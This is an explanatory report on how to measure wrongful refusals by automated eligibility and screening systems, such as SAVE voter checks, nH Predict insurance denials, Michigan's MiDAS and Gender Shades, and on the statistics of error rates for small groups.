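Both figures for Travis County describe voters who had already proved their citizenship to the state's Department of Public Safety. The 11 comes from the investigation, and the 65 comes from a legal filing in which the county urged the federal government to stop using SAVE on voters. Neither source explains the difference.

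Most of these shares are minimums, because a voter who never answers a letter may still be a citizen. In Denton County, 12 flagged voters proved they were citizens and another 14 had marked on their registration forms that they were not. Nobody knew the status of the other 58. The true share of citizens was therefore between 14% and 83%. The county's elections administrator removed the people who had missed the deadline, as the state had instructed, but suspected that most of those flagged were citizens.

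Some counties cannot calculate a share. Polk County, Florida, confirmed that 69 people flagged by SAVE were noncitizens. But when Putterman (2026), in *Is the federal SAVE tool booting naturalized citizens from voter rolls?*, asked how many people SAVE had flagged there and how many of them were citizens, the elections supervisor could not produce the numbers.

Texas announced the results of its own follow-up in September 2026, almost a year after reporting 2,724 potential noncitizens among more than 18 million voters. Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026) presented the announcement as an admission of how error-prone the search had been. Raw Story is a partisan outlet, but the county checks had already suggested the same.

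The Bipartisan Policy Center published a broader study in December 2026, based on detailed data from four jurisdictions. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports its main result, that 22% of flagged people were US citizens. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, reported the same study but wrote that SAVE misidentified at least one in five American voters. The one in five is a share of the people flagged, not of all the voters checked. If it were a share of all the voters checked, SAVE would have flagged about 10 million of the 49.5 million checked by January, instead of about 10,000.

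Suppose that 22% of the 25,000 flags reported by March 2026 were wrong. About 5,500 citizens, out of some 60 million names, would then have been wrongly flagged, or about one in 11,000. But an official deciding whether to act on a flag needs to know the chance that the flag is wrong, which would be more than one in five.

The 22% is also compatible with the 98% for manual reviews. If analysts reviewed 100,000 cases and wrongly flagged 2,000 citizens, they would be 98% accurate. If they flagged 9,000 people altogether, 22% of the flags would be wrong. Alternatively, USCIS may count a review as correct when the analyst has read the records properly, even if the records are out of date. The agency defines errors in much the same way for E-Verify.

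### Why naturalised citizens receive the flags

As in E-Verify, the weak point is that Social Security records may still list naturalised citizens as noncitizens. The records also have gaps, because the Social Security Administration only began recording citizenship about 40 years ago.

The Department of Homeland Security has better information in its own files, but it needs a person's immigration number to search them. A USCIS employee told Missouri officials that the agency could not always find this number. The employee also said that one voter was labeled a noncitizen in one search and a citizen in a later one because the department had gained access to passport data between the two. Missouri and Texas had therefore run their first searches before an important source of evidence was available. A USCIS manager said on a recorded call that the agency had tested the new version and released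 it within two weeks.

Some of the people affected never went through naturalisation. USCIS listed two common cases among its manual-review errors. One is a person who was born abroad to American parents and never obtained an official record of citizenship. The other is a child who arrived as a permanent resident and became a citizen automatically through a parent, but whose file still shows a green card.

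Earlier checks failed for similar reasons. Before the 2024 election, Alabama compared its voter rolls with a list of people who had once received noncitizen numbers from the Department of Homeland Security. Someone who naturalises may remain on such a list for life. According to Protect Democracy's *The SAVE tool, explained*, the state made 3,251 registrations inactive and later acknowledged that at least 2,074 of them, or 64%, belonged to eligible voters.

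A state could estimate the false-exclusion rate before it flags anyone. The Institute for Responsive Government's *Making Participation Possible* recommends that states submit a test batch of voters who have already proved their citizenship, together with invented records that SAVE should fail to confirm. The share of known citizens whom SAVE did not confirm would be a direct estimate of that rate. If the batch included enough naturalised citizens, the state could calculate their rate separately. A bill before the U.S. Congress would also require regular tests for accuracy and bias, with yearly results.

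### The government's defence and the court case

The Department of Justice argues that SAVE only reports whether the federal government can confirm someone's citizenship, never that the person is not a citizen, and that the states decide what to do next. On this view, the state has harmed a voter who loses a registration. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, made the same argument to the Texas Tribune and ProPublica, and denied that the agency had acted recklessly or failed to test the system.

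This describes the software's output correctly, but some states treated a failure to confirm as a finding. Missouri told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters from voting before anyone had checked the results. Texas sent its counties unreviewed lists and told clerks to remove people who did not respond to a demand for proof. The federal government also treated the flags as more than a failure to confirm, and referred more than 20,000 names to the investigative branch of the Department of Homeland Security.

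A better argument for SAVE is that it works well as a first screen. In Utah, driver's licence records left 71,314 voters with unclear status. SAVE reduced these to 8,836, which saved officials almost nine in ten checks, and staff then cleared all but 486 of those. A second Utah audit, in April 2026, found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely noncitizens among more than 2 million records. The Bipartisan Policy Center similarly concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the sole test of citizenship but is valuable as an initial screen. Jenks, who also defended E-Verify before Congress, told the Washington Times that she was "pretty happy" with 98% for a government programme.

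The League of Women Voters and other groups sued in September 2025. On 22 June 2026 a federal district judge in Washington ruled for them and struck down the 2025 changes. The League's *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Stay Pending Appeal* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the agencies had reused "citizenship data that they knew to be unreliable". The ruling rested mainly on privacy law, limits on the use of Social Security records and the agencies' failure to follow required procedures. The data's inaccuracy mattered because it showed that voters had been harmed, including League members who had faced attempts to cancel their registrations.

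USCIS then switched off bulk uploads and searches by Social Security number. In July a federal court in Florida ordered the agency to restore both for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, which had earlier settled with the government. On 4 September the appeals court in Washington refused, by two votes to one, to suspend the June ruling. The Supreme Court suspended that ruling on 25 September in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), with three justices dissenting, so the expanded system may operate while the appeal continues. Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal*, expects this to have little effect on how elections are run and thinks it may slightly improve the voter rolls.

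### How a stated accuracy affects reliance

The harm from a misleading accuracy figure depends partly on whether it changes what people do. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach tested this in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). Members of the public predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their partners again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The researchers varied the model's stated accuracy and measured how often participants switched to its answer.

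Participants followed the model more when its stated accuracy was higher, but this effect shrank once they had seen how the model performed on the tasks they were given. The experiment is old, and wrong guesses about speed dates do no harm. But its result suggests a problem for eligibility decisions, where officials may never learn that a refusal was wrong and so would lack the feedback to correct the impression they formed from the stated figure.

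Some of the election clerks did get feedback. The second name on Boone County's list belonged to a man whom the clerk's staff had registered at his naturalisation ceremony. The clerk decided not to remove anyone purely because SAVE had flagged them. Travis County's voter registrar also became more reluctant to send notices after learning that some flagged voters had already proved their citizenship. These cases fit the experimental result, but they are individual cases, and both officials knew about SAVE's reported problems.

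In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) showed people a model's accuracy and its confidence in each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence than confidence on whether participants followed the model. An official might therefore pay more attention to a reassuring overall figure than to a low confidence score for a particular applicant, though the study did not test officials.

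Explaining the figure better may not be enough. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy Affect Human Reliance on the System* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports two experiments, with 281 and 248 participants, in which people predicted loan outcomes with help from an AI system. Some received analogies explaining the system's accuracy, but these did not make them better at following the system when it was right and ignoring it when it was wrong. Participants tended to rely on the system too little, and the researchers suspected that they overestimated their own ability.

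Evidence about civil servants is less direct. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. The experiments compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert, but did not test different accuracy figures. None found that people followed the algorithm more than the expert. In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were more alert to bias because they took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities' use of an algorithm had discriminatory results.

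## Establishing who was wrongly refused

The counties that checked SAVE's flags could write to the voters and ask for proof, but most agencies never follow up with the people they have turned away, so they do not know how many were eligible. Without that number, nobody can calculate a false-exclusion rate.

### Why the truth is missing for refusals

An agency keeps learning about the people it accepts, because it pays them, renews their claims and sometimes audits them, but it usually learns nothing more about the people it refuses. Researchers call this gap the selective labels problem, where a label is the true answer in a case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of a court, which finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge grants bail, and a bank, which finds out whether an applicant would repay only if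 it lends the money. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in hiring, child welfare and student placement.

Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, but *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem in medicine, called verification bias, back to at least 1983. Doctors often give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, which can bias estimates of the first test's accuracy.

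Suppose auditors in the invented benefit scheme could check every acceptance but no refusals. They would find 44 mistakes among 79,608 accepted applicants and report that 99.94% of acceptances were correct. The groups would look almost equal, at 99.95% for group A and 99.71% for group B. The auditors would miss all 436 wrongful refusals, more than half of which were in group B. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns against comparing groups in this way, because a decision rule can make the accepted members of two groups look alike even when the full groups differ.

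The same paper distinguishes two versions of the problem. In one, the true answer exists for everybody, but the agency has not seen it. In the other, the answer exists only after an acceptance, as with whether a borrower repays a loan. Eligibility for a benefit, a job or a vote is normally of the first kind, so an investigator can often find the answer without reversing the refusal. There are four main ways to look for it.

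| Method | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Count successful appeals | Little, since the agency already has the records | It leaves out everyone who did not appeal |
| Re-review a random sample of refusals | Expert time on every case | Reviewers may repeat the original mistake or answer a different question |
| Let a random sample through | Money or risk from accepting ineligible people | Few of those let through may belong to a small group |
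| Compute the answer from the written rules | Legal and programming work | It assumes that the facts entered are correct |

### Appeals and the 90% alleged of nH Predict

The number of successful appeals is a rough minimum for the number of false exclusions. The share of appeals that succeed is much harder to interpret because the people who appeal are not typical of the people refused, as with E-Verify's contested mismatches.

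In the invented scheme, suppose half of the wrongly refused people in group A appeal, but only a tenth of those in group B. That makes 98 appeals from A and 24 from B, and all of them succeed. Ten people who were rightly refused also appeal and lose. The office therefore loses 122 of 132 appeals, or 92%, although only 2.1% of its 20,392 refusals were wrong. Judging by appeals alone, group A would also seem to have suffered four times as many wrongful refusals as group B, when it actually suffered fewer.

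In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, over its Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run versions of the public insurance mainly for older people. UnitedHealth used software called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with six million others in a database. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement to cut off care, knowing that it had a 90% error rate.

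The figure rests on the plaintiffs' allegation that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They make it "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but have not yet proved. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those two numbers, the proven errors would be fewer than two in every 1,000 denials, and nobody would know whether the rest were correct. The 0.2% comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance. In Medicare Advantage, people appealed 11.5% of denied requests for advance approval in 2024, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials appealed, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

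Better data now exist for nursing homes. The inspector general of the US health department examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. According to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests, patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. The American Hospital Association adds that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs nH Predict, denied 14% of the requests it handled, and insurers reversed 97% of its appealed denials.

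These figures give a range for the false-exclusion rate. Of every 100,000 requests, the insurers denied 12,000 and later reversed about 2,050 of those denials. If those were the only wrongful denials, 17% of denials were wrong and the false-exclusion rate was about 2.3%. If every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong, 99% of denials were wrong and the rate was about 12%. Both calculations assume that every approval was right and every reversed denial was wrong. Appeals alone cannot narrow the range.

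UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool. It says that the nurses and therapists who work as care coordinators may approve care but not deny it, and that they refer doubtful cases to a physician, who decides without relying on the software. The company concedes that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, but says they stopped using it for advance approvals in May 2023. If so, the 97% for June 2024 measures naviHealth's decisions, not the software's.

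The lawsuit may never settle how often the denials were wrong. In February 2025 the judge dismissed every claim except two based on contract law, which concern whether UnitedHealth broke its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court later ordered the company to hand over documents going back to January 2017, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

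### How much persistence a correction takes

Appeal figures are misleading partly because appealing is hard. *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, KFF Health News, 2026) describes the case of Marie Noon, a disabled woman in Michigan. In August 2025 she applied for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. She qualified through a programme for disabled people who work, but the state refused her in September. She won only in January 2026, after repeated appeals and with a lawyer's help. In the meantime she paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines.

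Noon's lawyer believes that the state's eligibility system failed to register her disability, although the state already held the evidence, and so applied the wrong income formula and found that she earned too much. Although Noon used to manage a bank, she wanted to give up several times. If she had, the state's records would have shown a correct refusal, just as E-Verify's advertised accuracy counts an uncontested mismatch as correct.

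Deloitte, the consulting firm that runs the system, said it had found no anomalies causing routine denials of disabled people. Michigan said it knew of no widespread problem. The lawyer's evidence is limited to two or three calls a month about this programme, which cannot establish how often people are wrongly denied.

Some errors do not appear as refusals. Mental health advocates told Michigan in 2024 that it was moving disabled people from full Medicaid into a plan that covers only family planning and sexual health. A count of acceptances and refusals would include these people as accepted. In January 2025 the state changed the software so that it checks every other kind of coverage before the limited plan, but said the change was not meant to correct an error.

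### Reviewing refusals again

A random sample of denials avoids the bias of looking only at those that people chose to appeal. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the same inspector general drew 250 denials at random from those that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians read the medical records in some of them. They found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the 80.7% of appealed denials that insurers reversed in 2024, although the years differ. It is also below the 17% minimum for nursing homes, but the sample covered all kinds of care. The inspector general now plans to review a sample of files on care after a hospital stay, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare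 Advantage*.

To convert such a result into a false-exclusion rate, the office would estimate the total number of wrongful refusals and divide it by the estimated number of eligible people. In the invented scheme, a review of 1,000 random refusals would find about 21 wrongful ones. This implies roughly 430 among all 20,392 refusals, and a false-exclusion rate of about 0.5%. The office would need a far larger sample to say anything about group B, because only about 31 of the 1,000 cases would come from that group.

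Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud and impose penalties, often with no human involved. The agency later reviewed every case that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. The numbers of reversed cases are calculated from the agency's percentages.

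| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then staff | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, about 7% of the total. Anyone relying on appeals would have missed most of the wrongful findings.

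A higher figure, 93%, is better known. It comes from the first 22,427 cases the agency reviewed, out of about 53,600 (Associated Press, 2017). Those cases were not a random sample, and the share fell to 85% once the agency had reviewed all the findings made by computer alone. University of Michigan (2024) still reported that the system's error rate had reached 93%.

The reviewers behind the 85% figure were deciding whether a person had committed fraud, not whether the person was entitled to the money. The agency reported that in most reversals the claimant had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. In those cases the fraud finding was wrong and the penalty undeserved, but the claimant was not eligible for the overpaid amount. Many of the reversals are therefore not false exclusions. The 85% is also a share of fraud findings rather than of eligible claimants, so it is not a false-exclusion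 rate.

Who counts as wrongly refused also depends on the standard of proof. An earlier release, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases involving staff. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those spent claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Reviewers then reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly wage records, which were often difficult to obtain. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming, but the agency could not prove it. Only 5% of the reversals were cases in which the agency found no overpayment at all.

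The agency finished the review two years after it had stopped making automatic findings, and was refunding more than $20.8 million. People whom MiDAS had wrongly accused also won a $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years.

### Letting a random sample through

When the correct decision depends on what happens after acceptance, reviewing refused applications again cannot establish who was wrongly refused. A bank, for example, cannot tell from a refused loan application whether the applicant would have repaid. It could instead lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. The bank could then use the share who repay to estimate how many good borrowers it has been turning away, without relying on complaints.

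Random acceptance can be expensive. If the invented benefit office paid a random 1,000 of the people it had refused, about 979 of them would be ineligible. The office could learn at least as much from a careful re-review, because each person was already either eligible or ineligible. For bail or the right to vote, random acceptance could also endanger the public or break the law. The method therefore suits loans, hiring and places on courses better than benefits or voter rolls.

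Repaid loans can be misleading evidence, because a borrower who repaid on one set of terms might have defaulted on a larger loan. A random sample of refusals may also include very few people from a small group.

### Computing the answer from the written rules

Many benefits have rules that leave no room for judgement, such as an income limit for each size of household. A researcher can turn these rules into a program and compare its answers with the system's. Escher and Banovic (2020), in *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology*, used this method to test Pennsylvania's "Do I Qualify?" website, which tells people whether they are likely to qualify for five benefits. Its answers are only advice, but someone wrongly told that they do not qualify may never apply.

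The audit had four steps:

1. Escher and Banovic built 68,983 realistic households from US census data for 2017. They estimated four details that the census survey lacked, such as a household's total assets.
2. A script entered each household on the website and recorded the answers.
3. A researcher with degrees in law and computer science turned the benefit rules into code, working from hundreds of pages of statutes and manuals.
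4. The researchers compared the two sets of answers and looked for patterns in the disagreements.

The rates below are calculated from their counts. For food assistance, the website did not collect all the information the rules require, so they wrote one version of the rules that was too narrow and one that was too broad.

| Benefit | Eligible households | Wrongly told they were ineligible | False-exclusion rate | Accuracy |
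|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child care, strictest reading | 3,198 | 3,198 | 100% | 95.4% |
| School meals | 3,310 | 19 | 0.6% | 98.6% |
| Food assistance, narrow version | 21,568 | 497 | 2.3% | 99.3% |
| Food assistance, wide version | 26,945 | 5,874 | 21.8% | 91.5% |

The website classified every household as ineligible for subsidised child care. It was still 95.4% accurate because few households were eligible. To rule out a fault in their script, the researchers entered the details of ten of the eligible families by hand, and the site rejected all ten.

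For school meals, the website's accuracy was 98.6% and its pooled false-exclusion rate was 0.6%. Of the 19 families it wrongly rejected, 16 qualified only because they had a foster child. The website had no question about foster children, and it rejected every family in the test that qualified only in this way, a false-exclusion rate of 100%.

The comparison can also locate the faulty rule. In one family of four, the parents had an income of $39,000 and their 16-year-old son earned $5,000. The limit for food assistance was $41,200, and the rules do not count a schoolchild's earnings. The website rejected the family but accepted it when a researcher changed the son's income to zero.

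Researchers can use this method without the agency's permission or real applicants. But it depends on their reading the law correctly, and the gap between 2.3% and 21.8% for food assistance shows how much a form's omissions can change the result. The method also tests only whether software applies the rules correctly to accurate facts, so it would not have caught E-Verify's wrongful flags on naturalised citizens, which came from out-of-date records.

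### When the recorded truth is wrong

Each of these methods compares decisions with some record of who was eligible. Suppose the invented office refused group B's 240 eligible people because its income register was out of date. If the reviewers consulted the same register, they would uphold all 240 refusals and calculate a false-exclusion rate of zero for the group.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes the best-known example. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex needs. The programme was for the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. Black patients tended to have less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were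 therefore sicker than white patients with the same score.

An audit that checked the scores only against costs would have found little wrong, because the scores predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with separate evidence of illness, such as chronic conditions and laboratory results. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients the algorithm selected automatically. Their share rose to 46.5% in a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Both figures are shares of the people selected, so they do not measure the rate of wrongful exclusion.

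Changing what the algorithm predicted had a smaller effect. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the researchers trained a model on costs, and 26.7% when they trained one on chronic conditions. They also worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined health and cost, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from such tools.

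Later research treats the choice of a stand-in as one of several problems that can occur together. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that a decision can also change the outcome later used to judge it. If a care programme works, a patient who joins may stay out of hospital, and will then appear in the records as someone who never needed the help. If an agency trains its next system on those records, the system could learn to refuse similar patients.

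## Breaking the error rate down by group

Once an office knows which eligible people it wrongly refused, it can easily calculate a false-exclusion rate for each group. The hard parts are choosing which groups to compare and finding enough people in the small ones.

### Five steps

1. Choose the groups before looking at any results.
2. Include combinations of characteristics, such as sex with skin tone.
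3. Calculate each group's false-exclusion rate.
4. Attach a margin of error to each rate.
5. Report the worst group's rate as well as the average.

An operator that chooses its groups after seeing the results can make a gap look much smaller. Suppose the invented benefit office merged the 1,600 eligible members of group B with 8,400 eligible members of group A as "other applicants". The new category would have 261 wrongful refusals among 10,000 eligible people, a rate of 2.6% instead of B's 15%.

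Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating chance variation as a real difference between groups. Suppose someone compares 20 groups that all have a true error rate of 5%, and tests 16 eligible people in each. There is a 98% chance that at least one group will show an error rate of 12.5% or more.

The obvious groups to choose are those that discrimination law protects, but the way a system works may suggest others. E-Verify's errors fell heavily on naturalised citizens, and the Pennsylvania benefits website failed families with foster children. Few demographic surveys would have separated out either group. *My Kind of Woman* (2024) tested three programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Their accuracy barely varied with perceived attractiveness for men but did for women, though much less in Amazon's program than in the other two.

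Breaking the error rate down by one characteristic at a time can hide gaps between groups defined by a combination of characteristics. For example, a system might wrongly refuse 2% of eligible lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men, but 10% of eligible darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 6% for each sex and 6% for each skin tone.

### Why a clean result from 16 people proves little

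Suppose the benefit office draws 1,000 applicants at random and establishes whether each one is eligible. About 20 will belong to group B, and about 16 of those will be eligible. The classifier wrongly refuses 15% of B's eligible members, so the chance that it accepts all 16 is 0.85¹⁶, or about 7%. In that case, the office could truthfully report that its test found no wrongful refusals in group B.

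Finding no errors among 16 people would prove little. If the false-exclusion rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁶, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 17%. At 95% confidence, the data would therefore still allow a false-exclusion rate of up to about 17%, which is higher than the true rate.

The "rule of three" is a quick approximation to this calculation. If a test of *n* eligible people finds no wrongful refusals, the true rate is at most about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 16 people the rule gives 19%, which is slightly too high, but it is more accurate for larger samples. The office can also use the rule to work out how many people to test. To support a claim that it refuses no more than 1% of a group's eligible members, it needs to test about 300 of them and find no wrongful refusals.

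A more typical test would find two wrongful refusals among the 16, a rate of 12.5%. Many textbooks give the margin of error as 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, but this method fails for small groups, for which statisticians have better methods.

| Method | 95% interval for 0 errors in 16 | 95% interval for 2 errors in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple textbook formula | 0% to 0% | −3.7% to 28.7% |
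| Exact | 0% to 20.6% | 1.6% to 38.3% |
| Wilson | 0% to 19.4% | 3.5% to 36.0% |

The simple formula gives no margin when there are no errors, and its range includes negative rates when there are two. The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, applies the reasoning behind the 17% to both ends. It excludes any true rate that would produce as few errors as were observed, or as many, less than 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit for no errors is 20.6% instead of 17% because the interval splits the 5% equally between its two ends.

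The Wilson interval comes from a formula in which *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of eligible people tested and *z* is 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is often wider than it needs to be. The Wilson interval is usually narrower and contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average, though less often for some rates. With either interval, 16 people are too few to tell a small problem from a very serious one.

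### Sampling the small group on purpose

To get 400 eligible members of group B by random sampling, the office would have to test about 25,000 applicants. It can get the same number from a test of 1,000 by oversampling group B, drawing 500 people from each group. With 400 eligible people in each sample, the office would on average find 60 wrongful refusals in group B and one in group A. The Wilson interval would be 11.8% to 18.8% for B and 0.04% to 1.4% for A, so chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

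To get the overall error rate, the office then needs to weight each group's rate by the group's real share of eligible people. Calculating it directly from the test results would give 61 ÷ 800, or 7.6%, which is 14 times the true rate of 0.545%, because half of the people tested came from a group that makes up only 2% of applicants.

Oversampling becomes harder for combinations of characteristics, because each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Five ethnic groups, two sexes, three age bands and three bands of skin tone make 90 combinations. A test of 4,000 people would average 44 per combination, and the rarest combinations might have none.

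One solution is a hierarchical model, which estimates the error rates for all groups together. The estimate for older Black women, for example, also uses the results for other older women and other Black women. The model moves each group's observed rate towards the rate predicted from the larger groups, and it moves the rates for the smallest groups furthest. This prevents many false alarms, but it can also hide an error rate that really is high.

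Suppose the office finds two wrongful refusals among 16 eligible members of group B, and uses a model that gives the overall rate of 0.545% as much weight as 50 extra people. The estimate for B is then (2 + 0.27) ÷ 66, or 3.4%, less than a quarter of the true rate. An operator that uses such a model should also publish the raw counts, so that readers can see how much of the estimate comes from the group's own data.

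### When the agency has not recorded the groups

An agency that never asks applicants about their ethnicity cannot sort its errors by ethnic group. The best solution is to ask the people in the test sample. If that is impossible, analysts in the United States often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with the ethnic make-up of their neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they belong to each of six groups.

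Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, examine what happens when analysts use such probabilities to compare error rates. Instead of counting the members of a group, the analyst adds up the probabilities of membership:

estimated false-exclusion rate = total probability among wrongly refused people ÷ total probability among all eligible people

Suppose the invented office uses a proxy like this to identify group B. The proxy gives B's eligible members an average probability of 60% of belonging to B, and A's an average of 0.8%, so the probabilities add up to 1,600, the correct size of the group. If the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to who was refused, the probabilities among the wrongly refused add up to about 145.6, of which 144 comes from group B. The estimated error rate for B is therefore 9.1% instead of 15%. The estimate for group A rises from 0.25% to 0.37%,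 because some of B's errors now count towards A. The ratio between the groups' rates falls from 60 to about 25.

A proxy can also exaggerate the rate of wrongful refusal for B. Suppose the wrongful refusals are concentrated in neighbourhoods where many members of B live. The wrongly refused members of B might then have an average estimated probability of 90% of belonging to B, and the wrongly refused members of A an average of 50%. If the probabilities for all eligible people still add up to 1,600, the estimated rate for B is 19.6%.

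Wastvedt and colleagues derive a formula for the bias in large samples. For the false-exclusion rate it is:

bias = ((1 − *w*) × *r* × *a* − *w* × (1 − *r*) × *b*) ÷ *s*

Here *w* is the group's estimated rate, *r* is the rate for everyone and *s* is the group's share of eligible people. The average error in the probabilities is *a* among the wrongly refused and *b* among the rightly accepted. In the example with the 9.1% estimate, *a* is about −0.22 and *b* is about 0.001. The formula gives a bias of −5.9 percentage points, the difference between the 9.1% estimate and the true rate of 15%.

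The office can't calculate *a* and *b* without knowing who really belongs to the group. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore recommend trying a range of plausible values and reporting the range of results, widened to allow for sampling error. If the office kept *b* the same and varied *a* from −0.3 to 0.1, the corrected rate for group B would range from about 7% to 17%. Even the lowest of these is far above the overall rate of 0.5%, so the office could conclude that group B's error rate is a serious problem even without knowing the exact rate.

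### Gender Shades and the audits that followed

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known breakdown of error rates by combined groups, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the companies have since replaced the software. Buolamwini and Gebru thought the existing test sets contained too few darker-skinned people, so they collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave the definitive rating of each person's skin type, and the researchers determined each person's sex from their name, title and appearance.

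| Faces that the program labelled wrongly | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The Face++ figure for lighter-skinned women may be a misprint, since the program's 4.7% error rate for all lighter-skinned people implies a figure of nearly 10%. The paper also calls these rates one minus the "positive predictive value", which would mean they are shares of the faces given a particular label, but the numbers are consistent only if they are shares of each group's faces. If a service for women had used one of these programs to screen applicants, the program's error rate for darker-skinned women would have been their false-exclusion rate.

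Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but between 61% and 72% of the errors. Looking at sex and skin type separately would have understated how often the systems got these women wrong. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

The overall figure also depends heavily on who is in the test. IJB-A, a US government set of faces, was 59.4% lighter-skinned men and 4.4% darker-skinned women. With that mix and the same error rates for each group, Microsoft's overall accuracy would have been 97.8% instead of 93.7%, even though its program would still have mislabelled one in five darker-skinned women.

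The study does not give margins of error for these rates, but readers can calculate them. It included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the 95% interval for Microsoft's 20.8% error rate runs from about 16% to 26%. Microsoft's 0.0% rate for lighter-skinned men is based on about 385 faces, so by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 0.8%. The gap is much too large to be due to chance. But these intervals account only for random sampling error, and the faces came from official portraits of members of parliament, who are not a random sample of the people who might use the software.

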